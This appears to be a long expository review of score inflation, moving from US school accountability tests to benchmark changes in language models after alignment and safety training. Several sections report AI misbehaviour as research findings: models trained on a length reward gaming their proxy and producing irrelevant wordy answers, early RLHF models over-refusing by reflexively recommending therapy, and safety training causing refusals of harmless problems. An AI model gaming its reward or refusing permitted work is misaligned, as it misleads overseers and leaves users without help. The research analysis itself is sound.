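Kentucky's teachers gave a similar account in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996). The teachers attributed the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge. However, the state's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a government-funded reanalysis upheld the rise after some people suspected it came from excluding more students with disabilities. An audit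 after two years may come too early to detect real improvement.

Texas had even more celebrated gains. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared them with the state's results on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, where scores were also rising nationally. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43, substantially more than in the country as a whole, although the state test again showed a larger gain. So Texas students had learned more mathematics, but less than the state test suggested.

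Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others (correlations of 0.71 to 0.88). But a school's average on the state mathematics test had almost no relation to its average on the other mathematics test (a correlation of 0.02). Uniform inflation of state scores would not explain this, because it would have left the ranking of schools unchanged. As the researchers acknowledge, twenty schools from one region are too few to support a conclusion about the state.

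Gaps of this kind are common across states but not universal. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, found the same pattern in many studies but does not consider it definitive proof of inflation, because two tests never have identical content. Score trends can differ even when there is little pressure to raise scores. In the 1970s, the scores of Iowa's eighth-graders fell nearly twice as fast on one test as the same cohorts' scores did on another a year later. A twofold difference between a state test and NAEP would be weak evidence of inflation on its own. Kentucky's fourfold difference, on tests that were supposed to cover the same material, is much harder to dismiss. In the field's standard handbook, Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, endorse the conclusion that evidence gathered when little depends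 on a test cannot justify using it for accountability.

### Phelps's objection

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, accepts that scores can be inflated but blames cheating and lax security. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, he returns to the scandal that started the debate. In 1987 John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, found that elementary students in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. Out-of-date averages explained some of this, but schools also ran the tests themselves, and teachers could often read the questions beforehand. Phelps points out that almost none of these tests had formal consequences. South Carolina guarded its graduation exam closely but left its commercial test largely unprotected, and Cannell reported inflation only on the commercial test.

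This objection is partly about the definition of "high-stakes". Phelps calls a test high-stakes only if law or regulation attaches consequences to the result. The researchers he criticises also counted a test as high-stakes if newspapers published its results, and Koretz holds that the stakes depend on whether teachers feel strong pressure to raise scores.

Phelps also tested his explanation with Cannell's data. He measured inflation by how far a state's commercial test scores exceeded the national midpoint, after subtracting the state's advantage or disadvantage on NAEP. Inflation averaged 10.6 points in states with lax security and 8.9 in states with tight security, as he expected. But in his regression, which controlled for other factors, tighter security was associated with slightly more inflation, and the association was far from significant (p = 0.61). States with some kind of high-stakes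 test had less inflation, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.09). With 20 states and four explanatory variables, the regression provides little evidence either way. Phelps acknowledges that states may have described their security for a different test from the one whose scores he analysed.

His strongest predictor of inflation was a low NAEP score, which he interprets as a sign that weak states inflated their results to compensate. Some of that relation may come from how he calculated inflation, which involved subtracting NAEP results. A state whose NAEP score was too low by chance would automatically seem to have more inflation.

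The 1991 audit is a better test of the cheating explanation. If teachers had leaked the exact questions, allowed extra time or changed answers, students should have done worse on the parallel form that the researchers gave them, but they did about equally well. This evidence is limited because only about 135 students took that form in each subject, and some may have benefited from having just taken a similar test. More recent research cited by Koretz found larger gains on material that had counted heavily in earlier years' tests. One would expect this if teachers were studying old tests, whereas a leak of the current questions should help students on every question.

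Phelps rightly complains that nobody can replicate a study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. Cheating may also have contributed to score inflation in Texas, where teachers gave the state test to their own students and investigators had documented cases of cheating. Phelps also cites the economist John Bishop, who found that students in places with graduation exams did better on separate tests with no consequences. Those places may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that pressure can also produce learning that carries over. The case that lax security is the general cause of score inflation remains weak, since Phelps's own regression does not support it.

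### Gains and general ability

Psychologists have studied the same question using batteries of intelligence tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and *factor analysis* summarises this shared variation as a general factor, called *g*. A test's *loading* is how strongly its scores depend on *g*. If practice improved general ability, it should raise scores most on the tests with the highest loadings.

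The *method of correlated vectors* checks this by correlating each test's loading on *g* with its average gain. Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier applied it in 2007 to 64 studies in which people took the same tests twice. *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes* (Estrada, Ferrer and colleagues, 2015) reports that they found a perfect negative correlation and concluded that the gains were specific to the tests and unrelated to *g*. In a 2001 paper on practice and coaching, subtitled "Quite a lot of g", te Nijenhuis and two other colleagues had been less categorical.

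A negative correlation between score gains and tests' loadings on general ability doesn't rule out a gain in general ability. Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and general ability rises by 0.2 standard deviations. That alone adds 0.16, 0.12 and 0.08 to the scores. If people also learn tricks that add 0.04, 0.18 and 0.32, the total gains are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The correlation with the loadings is then exactly −1, even though general ability has improved. The method shows only which tests gained more than others, so tripling every gain would leave the correlation unchanged. The psychologist James Flynn objected that nobody could dismiss such large improvements on so many demanding tasks just because they had the wrong pattern.

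Estrada and colleagues used a stronger method, which models the factor and the test averages together. They gave four tests to 477 psychology students twice, four weeks apart. In between, one randomly chosen group practised memory tasks, another practised tasks requiring speed and attention, and a third did nothing. All three groups improved by the same amount, so the gains came from having taken the tests before or from something else the groups shared.

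The researchers then asked whether a rise in the common factor could explain the gains. If so, the score on each test should have risen in proportion to the test's loading on that factor. The last column of the table shows the gains this would predict, calculated from the estimated loadings and the gain in spatial relations.

| Test | Average before | Average after | Gain | Gain expected from the spatial result |
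|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 12.10 | 15.03 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Abstract reasoning | 12.04 | 12.25 | 0.21 | 2.72 |
| Verbal reasoning | 11.71 | 13.29 | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| Raven's matrices (visual puzzles) | 10.47 | 11.88 | 1.41 | 1.78 |

The model that attributed the gains to a rise in a common factor fitted badly, and Estrada and colleagues concluded that the factor did not account for the gains. But most of the misfit in the table comes from the abstract reasoning test. Everyone answered the odd-numbered questions in the first session and the even-numbered ones in the second. If the even-numbered abstract reasoning questions were harder, a gain on that test might not have shown up in the scores. The study therefore gives only moderate support to the view that practice raises scores without improving the underlying ability. An earlier study by Schmiedek and colleagues, in which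 204 adults practised twelve tasks, did find improvement in the underlying factors.

### Whether preparation makes scores predict better

A test can also be checked by how well its scores predict something outside testing, such as later grades, but this doesn't show whether a gain is real. If preparation added exactly 50 points to everyone's score, the scores would predict grades just as well as before, even if nobody had learned anything. In Estrada and colleagues' experiment, the students' ranking on the common factor barely changed between sessions, although their scores rose. Similarly, Neal argues that GRE scores can still rank applicants reliably after they have all learned test-taking strategies, provided that the more able applicants find those strategies no harder to learn than others do.

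Preparation can even make scores better predictors, as it seems to have done on the GRE's old analytical section. Powers (1985), in *Effects of test preparation on the validity of a graduate admissions test*, also found signs that prepared candidates' analytical scores depended less on their verbal and quantitative scores. One possible reason is that unprepared candidates had needed verbal skill to understand the instructions. Preparation had no consistent effect on how strongly answers to the section's questions correlated with one another.

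## Benchmark scores before and after alignment training

Most studies of language models use a simpler design than the school audits. Researchers test a model on a set of benchmarks, train it to behave as an assistant, and run the same benchmarks again. The results mattered to AI companies because customers might avoid aligned models if alignment made them less capable. The early studies found both losses and gains, and the conditions in which each appeared offer some clues to their causes.

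### An assistant prompt instead of training

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for an alignment tax at Anthropic before the company had published any work on RLHF. They tested models with 13 million to 52 billion (52B) parameters, and before each test question they placed 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, the conversations lowered the smaller models' scores and noticeably raised those of the 13B and 52B models. On Lambada, where a model supplies the last word of a passage, the conversations lowered scores slightly at every size.

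The weights were the same with and without the conversations, so no model had learned or forgotten anything, and the prompt alone can produce an alignment tax or bonus. Besides adding the conversations, the researchers reworded each programming problem as a request to the assistant and began the assistant's reply with a statement that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. That statement alone might make a large model more likely to continue with working code.

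The assistant prompt lowered scores on Lambada, but text formatting had a much larger effect. The official version of the test has stray spaces and no capital letters, and models scored very differently on a tidied version.

Askell and colleagues also built the effect of the prompt into the weights, a method they called *context distillation*. They trained a model to give, without the prompt, the same next-token probabilities that the original model gave with it. The distilled models again scored slightly lower on Lambada, by a similar amount. Anthropic then started RLHF from models of this kind.

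### A bonus that disappeared with solved examples

In the RLHF experiments, Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests: MMLU, Lambada, OpenBookQA, the easy and hard parts of ARC, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a short description) and TriviaQA (trivia questions without answer options). RLHF lowered the zero-shot average of small models. After RLHF, the 13B and 52B models scored higher than their base models zero-shot, but about the same few-shot.

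The large RLHF models lost their lead when they and the models without RLHF both saw solved examples. This suggests that RLHF had mostly taught them what kind of answer the test requires, which the examples also show. If it had taught them new facts or better reasoning, they should have kept their lead.

Alternatively, RLHF may have taught the models something real but made them worse at using examples. The formula for accuracy from the worked model, r × [k + (1 − k)/m], shows how the two effects could cancel. Suppose a base model knows 60% of the items on a four-option test, and the scoring program can read 80% of its answers zero-shot and all of them few-shot. The model scores 56% zero-shot and 70% few-shot. If RLHF only makes every answer readable, the trained model scores 70% in both settings. But a trained model that knows 70% of the items and gives readable answers 90% of the time in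 both settings also scores about 70% in each.

This could explain the result only if the gain in knowledge and the loss in legibility cancelled almost exactly at two model sizes. It is therefore the less likely explanation, though OpenAI did find that RLHF can hurt few-shot scores in particular.

Besides showing the format, examples may help a base model recall facts that it would otherwise fail to produce. The disappearance of the bonus is therefore better evidence that alignment training added no new knowledge than that its effect was purely cosmetic.

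The prompts in Bai and colleagues' appendix list the answer options with letters for MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA. They note that this tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores, so accuracy seems to jump suddenly with model size, which they call "arguably misleading". RLHF might have raised scores on these tests by improving a format skill called symbol binding, the ability to connect a letter with its answer. However, the large models also improved zero-shot on HellaSwag and Lambada, where the prompt lists no options, so symbol binding can explain only part of the gains.

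TriviaQA was the one test on which RLHF did not help the large models. It is also the only one of the seven that requires models to supply a fact without options or a passage, so new factual knowledge should have been easiest to see there. The result is consistent with RLHF having taught the models few facts. But the format could also have hidden an improvement, because the accepted answers are bare names such as "My Fair Lady", and a model trained for conversation may be less inclined to reply with just a name.

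Programming tests provide a further check because they have no answer options. Bai and colleagues applied the same RLHF to models already trained on Python code. The crowdworkers' conversations contained very little code, yet the large models got better at writing working functions. The improvement remained when the researchers chose the best sampling settings for each model. But a base code model with a couple of code examples in its prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model, so a short prompt could produce the whole improvement without RLHF.

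Two details make the results harder to generalise. RLHF began from distilled models, so the difference from the base models includes the effect of distillation. Half of the text used for distillation came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The human feedback came from conversations with 52B models, so it may have suited small models poorly. Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

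### Losses in InstructGPT

Alignment training lowered some benchmark scores even for OpenAI's large models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, first to imitate answers written by contractors and then with RLHF. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But plain RLHF lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag, and translation from French to English. The losses were especially clear in few-shot tests.

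HellaSwag scores fell after RLHF at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic. The companies used different training data and test prompts, so it is hard to say why. Even for InstructGPT, the direction of the change depended on the test, since it had easily beaten GPT-3 when Robinson and colleagues scored the models on the letter of the answer they chose.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the score losses on every test by mixing pretraining data into RLHF. At each step, they adjusted the weights both to earn more reward and to make samples of pretraining text more probable, using eight times as many of these samples as RLHF episodes. The mixture raised HellaSwag scores above GPT-3's, but the model remained behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for moving away from the model as it was before RLHF, but this reduced the reward considerably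 and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores.

*GPT-Fathom* (2023), an independent evaluation of OpenAI's models, found a similar pattern in the next generation. On most benchmarks except in coding, the RLHF model text-davinci-003 did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the strong base model code-davinci-002. Training on demonstrations helped weak base models more than strong ones, which seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that larger models benefit more. Both could be true if very small models cannot do the tests in any format, while very strong base models can already follow the format and have little left to gain.

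### Near-equal averages on GPT-4's exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability.

The test conditions were unusually fair to the base model. Each prompt contained five solved questions with explanations. The model wrote an explanation for the new question, and in some runs the software then added the words "The answer is therefore" and an opening bracket, so the model only had to supply a letter. A base model is unlikely to get the format wrong with this much help. The near-tie therefore resembles Anthropic's few-shot result, and does not show how the two models would have compared zero-shot. OpenAI left the essay and short-answer sections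 out of the comparison because its method there probably favoured a model that could follow instructions.

The individual exams varied much more than the average.

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 20.0 | 32.0 | +12.0 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 | +10.0 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 | −8.9 |
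| AP Microeconomics | 90.0 | 76.7 | −13.3 |

Of the 28 exam scores, 13 rose and 15 fell, by an average of 5.5 points in either direction. Many of these changes may be due to chance. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so a rise of 12 points means three more correct answers. If we treat the exams as a random sample of possible exams, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from about −2 to +3 points. This rules out a large overall effect on exams like these, but not a small loss or gain. It also can't show whether RLHF made the model better at chemistry and worse at economics.

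### Wordy answers

A model can lose points for a correct answer if it adds words. Ouyang and colleagues scored DROP by *F1*, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the expected answer (precision, P) with the share of the expected words that the model produced (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

One sample question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". If a model answers "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", it is correct but earns 46% of the credit. Such scoring usually ignores articles, which leaves ten words, and three of them match, so precision is 0.3 and recall is 1. InstructGPT's contractors were not looking for the shortest answer, so RLHF could plausibly have trained the model to reply in sentences like this.

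Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested the effect of verbosity by writing the reward function themselves. They used reinforcement learning to train an instruction-tuned model to maximise simple features of its replies, such as length. They tested it on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks scored by ROUGE-L, which also measures overlap with an expected answer. The table also shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's replies to those of a reference model.

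| What the training rewarded | Preferred by GPT-4 (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| Length | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Length without repetition | 41.6 | 13.1 |
| Length without repetition, and relevance to the question | 41.5 | 22.6 |
| The same for open questions; similarity to a reference answer for closed ones | 37.2 | 34.9 |
| The same two rewards, with question types assigned at random | 34.8 | 28.4 |
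| Scores from StarlingRM-34B, a trained preference model | 44.0 | 17.3 |

Rewarding length alone cut the task score by almost four fifths. Rewarding length only on open-ended questions eliminated the loss. The row with random question types shows that avoiding the loss depended on matching the reward to the question type. The last row is the closest to ordinary alignment training because the reward came from a preference model. In that row, the judge rated the replies highest, but the task score was half the original.

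Even here, verbosity explains only part of the result. GPT-4 judged 88.2% of the model's sentences relevant to the question before training with the length reward and only 64.5% after, so the model was also answering badly. The reward for closed questions also gave the model practice in producing correct answers, which may have offset some damage unrelated to length.

### Refusals and unfamiliar prompts

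A model may also lose points by declining to answer. Ouyang and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and told them to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 more often stated something false with confidence. Most benchmarks give no credit for such caution. Early in Anthropic's project, RLHF models often recommended therapy or professional help in response to any remotely sensitive question. Such a reply to a psychiatry exam question would count as wrong, but it would lower the score only on tests where the model writes its own answer.

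Other losses may come from a prompt unlike anything in the alignment training. Bai and colleagues explain that RLHF concentrates a model's probability on a narrower range of texts, so every answer a rigid test accepts may have become improbable. They ran into this when they tried to measure gender bias by comparing the probabilities of male and female words after phrases like "The CEO was a". RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as base models to continue with a gendered word, so the comparison would have been mostly noise. The researchers could measure bias in both kinds of model after they put the gendered word before the occupation and made other changes to the sentence.

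Something similar may have happened to InstructGPT on HellaSwag. Ouyang and colleagues scored each listed continuation by its average log probability per token, so the model wrote nothing and could not lose points for wordiness or refusal. The passages read like captions from video websites, and one begins "Wakeboarding: Then, a woman and a man water ski". A model trained on helpful replies may estimate the probability of such text less accurately while still understanding the scene as well as before.

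Forgotten facts can't easily explain the SQuAD and DROP losses either, because those tests supply the passage that contains the answer. The model may instead have lost some of its skill at finding answers in a passage.

### What a recovered score implies

Researchers have several ways to restore lost points. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared many of them on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They instruction-tuned it, then repeatedly trained it on whichever of its own replies a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions, including the ARC tests, rose and then fell.

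This difference could reflect verbosity, because Lin and colleagues scored reading and translation by word overlap but the common-sense questions by accuracy. The tasks also test different skills, and training on English conversations may well make a model worse at translating French.

The remedy that worked best was simply to average the weights. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ for the weights after it, the averaged model is

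(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2, which Lin and colleagues recommend, four fifths of each weight comes from the earlier model. Averaging kept more of the old skills for a given level of reward than almost all the alternatives. It also did better on two of three groups of tests than mixing in pretraining data, even when the researchers used four times as much of that data as RLHF data. They improved the method further by choosing a separate α for each third of the model's layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a publicly released chat model, this version raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, common sense from 66.3 to 66.6 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. GPT-4 also preferred its replies slightly more often than before.

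This recovery does not show whether RLHF had erased the old skills or only hidden them, because averaging mixes the old weights back in. Even if RLHF had completely erased a fact from θ, the fact would still be in θ₀, and a mixture made mostly of θ₀ might well contain it. Averaging does show that a model can combine much of the old skill with much of the new behaviour.

It is similarly unclear why mixing pretraining data into alignment training helped restore InstructGPT's benchmark scores. Ordinary text lets a model rehearse facts and skills, but it also keeps the model familiar with text that isn't a conversation, and either effect could explain the recovery.

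Recovering the lost performance with a different prompt would be more informative. If an aligned model answers a question correctly when the prompt is reworded, with no change to its weights, it must still have had the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because a better prompt might exist. The evidence on losses in these early studies comes mainly from retraining and averaging, so it gives little indication of how much the models had forgotten.

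### Safety training in reasoning models

Since 2025, research on alignment taxes has focused on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and usually get much of their skill from training on mathematics and code. *Safety Tax* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, reports that reasoning training made a model better at reasoning but less safe, and that later safety training restored its safety but reduced its reasoning ability. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the team used two safety datasets, and the one that made the model safer also reduced its reasoning ability more.

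The evidence doesn't support the survey's definition of the safety tax as something that "inevitably" accompanies safety training. Bai and colleagues trained large models for both helpfulness and harmlessness and found no average loss, although they tested general knowledge, not long chains of reasoning.

How developers do the safety training seems to matter. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes research in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, and a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. If freezing works, some of the loss presumably comes from changes to those weights. But those changes could have damaged the model's reasoning or just made it stop reasoning too soon, and a lower score on a mathematics test would not show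 which.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gives the safety tax a formal definition. Let J(θ₀) be a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards. The change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

and if Δ is negative, the size of the drop is the tax. *SAVeR²* proposes to avoid the tax by first teaching the model to reason about safety, then selecting training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally applying reinforcement learning with several rewards that a program can check. The definition is useful for comparing training methods. It attributes the drop to safety training but doesn't distinguish among the possible mechanisms, so a refusal to solve a harmless problem counts in the same way as an error in algebra.

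*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) isolates the effect of the training method more cleanly because it applies different kinds of post-training to the same base checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through pretraining. The post-training was on mathematics, so this is evidence about RLVR and not about alignment training. On six general benchmarks outside mathematics, models trained to imitate given solutions scored 4 to 8 percentage points lower on average than the base checkpoint, while models trained by reinforcement learning scored about the same as the checkpoint.

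Because every version started from the same pretrained model, differences in pretraining can't explain the gap, as they might if we compared models from different companies. The result also shows that how much post-training lowers performance varies. It doesn't show whether imitation erased general knowledge or taught the models to treat every question like a mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning adjusts replies that the model already produces, which may change its other behavior less than imitating someone else's solutions.

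### Why two scores are not enough

A before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of training better in a model than in students, because a model's weights don't change on their own between tests. If researchers keep the prompt and the scoring method the same, they can attribute any difference beyond random variation to the training. But as with the randomised coaching experiments on the SAT, the comparison doesn't show what the training changed.

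Whether alignment training appears to raise or lower scores depends on the starting point. Bai and colleagues compared their RLHF models with base models, but Lin and colleagues compared theirs with a model that had already had instruction tuning. Suppose a base model scores 50%, instruction tuning raises this to 62%, and RLHF lowers it to 58%. The final score is four points below the instruction-tuned model's but eight points above the base model's. If much of the first rise came from learning the answer format, a study that starts after instruction tuning will mostly miss that gain and will be more likely to report an alignment tax.

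Training can also have several effects that offset each other. It might make answers easier to extract and improve arithmetic but encourage refusals on medical questions, and the total score could end up nearly unchanged, as it did on GPT-4's exams. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Testing both models zero-shot and few-shot helps, because it shows how much a base model gains from seeing the format, but five solved examples are little practice compared with thousands of training conversations. A fairer comparison would give the base model as much preparation for the test as the aligned model has had.

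## Experiments that give every model the same test preparation

Researchers can equalise preparation by *fine-tuning* every model (training it a little further) on the same practice material just before the test. A score difference caused only by unequal practice should then disappear, but a model with more knowledge should stay ahead. In the earlier example of a four-option test, if practice makes every answer readable, any model that can answer 60% of the items without guessing would score 70%, and one that can answer 70% without guessing would score 77.5%.

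Researchers decide exactly how many examples each language model trains on, so they can equalise test preparation across models. Sending the same materials to every GRE candidate would not have done this, because people use such materials to different degrees.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the phrase *training on the test task* for any use of knowledge about a test to decide how to train a model. It differs from training on the test questions themselves, which researchers agree is cheating. A developer might add exam-style questions to the pretraining data, or try several mixtures of text and keep the one with the best benchmark scores, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark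 examples. None of this breaks a rule. Most developers don't publish their data, so outsiders can't look up how much of this kind of training a model has had.

### Newer and older base models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention this kind of test preparation in late 2023. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems. Each prompt included five solved examples.

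Models usually score higher when developers spend more *compute*, or arithmetic operations, on pretraining. To compare newer and older models at equal compute, the researchers fitted the regression

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε,

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing and ε is random noise. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. The max term is zero until log C reaches cₑ, and then the predicted score rises at the rate α. The coefficient θ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

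On MMLU, θ was 7.3 percentage points, and on GSM8K it was 19.1. The researchers then fine-tuned every model and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The gap shrank to half a percentage point on both tests, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fine-tuning greatly improved the older models' scores, which had often started at the level of random guessing, but added little to the newer models' scores.

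The original gaps had appeared even though every prompt contained five solved examples, so few-shot prompting doesn't fully make up for missing practice. The few-shot comparisons at Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore still have been somewhat unfair to the base models.

The fine-tuning settings may have suited older models better. To check this on MMLU, the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the weights, and kept the older models' original settings. The newer models moved from half a point behind to half a point ahead, still not a significant difference.

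They also created a gap on purpose, using only older models. They fine-tuned copies on the practice material and compared them with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than newer models had led older ones. When both groups then received the full preparation, the lead vanished. The table gives each gap in percentage points, with absolute values in the last column.

| Comparison | Test | Gap before equal preparation | Gap after |
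|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older base models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older instruction and chat models | MMLU | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| | GSM8K | 15.4 | 2.7 |

The experiment with copies shows that practice can produce a gap as large as the original one, and that equal preparation removes a gap known to come from practice. But it doesn't prove that practice caused the original gap.

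Unequal practice can also make one developer's models look much better than another's. Before the fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 models outscored Llama 2 and Pythia models of similar compute, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Newer models can still be more useful, since θ compares models with equal compute. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train, but it is far cheaper to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

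### The same questions with and without letters

Changing the scoring method gives the clearest evidence about format. Evaluators normally use cloze scoring for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, so the model never sees a list of options. Under cloze scoring, newer and older models with equal compute differed by 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as lettered multiple choice, in the style of MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning every model on the MMLU practice questions reduced these leads to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

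They made the opposite change to MMLU, switching it to cloze scoring, and its gap fell from about seven points to 0.8 without any fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they "know more".

Leaked test questions would not easily explain this pattern. A model that had memorised the answers to ARC should also have an advantage under cloze scoring, unless it had memorised only the answer letters.

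Cloze scoring lowers the scores of strong models, so it could hide some of a real advantage. But it would have to shrink the MMLU gap more than eightfold, and cloze scores still rose smoothly as compute increased. It could have hidden a real difference of one or two points, but it is very unlikely to have hidden a difference of seven.

Research on pretraining also suggests that models acquire knowledge before they learn to use option letters. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the ability to complete factual statements emerged after about 70,000 training steps, and the ability to answer multiple-choice questions after about 99,000. Practice can make the second ability emerge earlier. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned older models on 64,000 questions, the estimated compute at which models begin to beat chance on MMLU fell from about 10²² to about 6 ×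 10²⁰ operations.

### What the practice may have taught

The GSM8K result is much harder to interpret than the MMLU one, because 600,000 worked problems may teach mathematics as well as format. Suppose an older model can solve 30% of a test's problems and a newer one 50%, and both state their answers clearly. If long training then teaches both to solve 70%, the gap disappears, just as it would if format had caused it. Equal scores after preparation therefore show only that the preparation could supply whatever the weaker model lacked, whether mathematics or format.

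GSM8K has no option letters, and the five examples in the prompt already showed how to set out a solution, so a 19-point gap is unlikely to come mostly from answer format. Practice at solving such problems is a more plausible explanation, and it may well have made the newer models better at elementary mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since their term covers practice in both the skill and the format. But we can't tell from their GSM8K result how much of a score gain is test-taking skill.

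The practice questions for MMLU are less likely to have taught its content. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that these questions are largely reading-comprehension exercises, while MMLU tests knowledge of subjects such as law. The practice questions are therefore a poor way to fill gaps in knowledge, and the cloze result independently supports the same conclusion.

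*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that mathematics practice teaches only format. It measures how much information must be added to a model to reach a given score. The base version of SmolLM3, a small open model, reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with an adaptation of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. A description of the answer format would fit in a few hundred bytes. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and adaptations larger than about 10⁴ bits made almost no difference to its score. These sizes are upper limits, since other ways of adapting the base model might have needed less information, but they fit poorly with the idea that the base model lacked only the format.

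### The causal assumptions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state the assumptions they need to conclude that practice caused the gap. They can't observe how much practice a model had during pretraining, so they treat fine-tuning as an intervention that equalizes it across models. This works only if additional practice eventually stops helping and every model reaches that point. Otherwise, a model that started with more practice would still be ahead. They also assume that practice after pretraining has much the same effect as practice during it.

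To test the second assumption, they trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using their compute and score. The classifier was right 65% of the time for MMLU and 74% for GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%. When the older models had first trained on 64,000 practice examples, its accuracy fell to about 52% on both. So newer models score like older models that have practised, although similar scores don't prove that the two groups acquired their skills in the same way.

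The researchers then estimated how much of the newer models' lead practice explains. Practice accounted for 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The remainder was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The 95% confidence interval for GSM8K runs from about −6 to +6 points, so the experiment could not rule out that newer models are several points better at mathematics for reasons unrelated to practice.

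Equal preparation closed less of the gap on some harder tests. The researchers tried the fine-tuned models, without any new practice material, on five more benchmarks where newer models had significantly outscored older ones. The gap fell from 1.4 points to 0.2 on GPQA and from 1.5 to nearly zero on MuSR, a reasoning test. But it fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Both of these remaining gaps were statistically significant.

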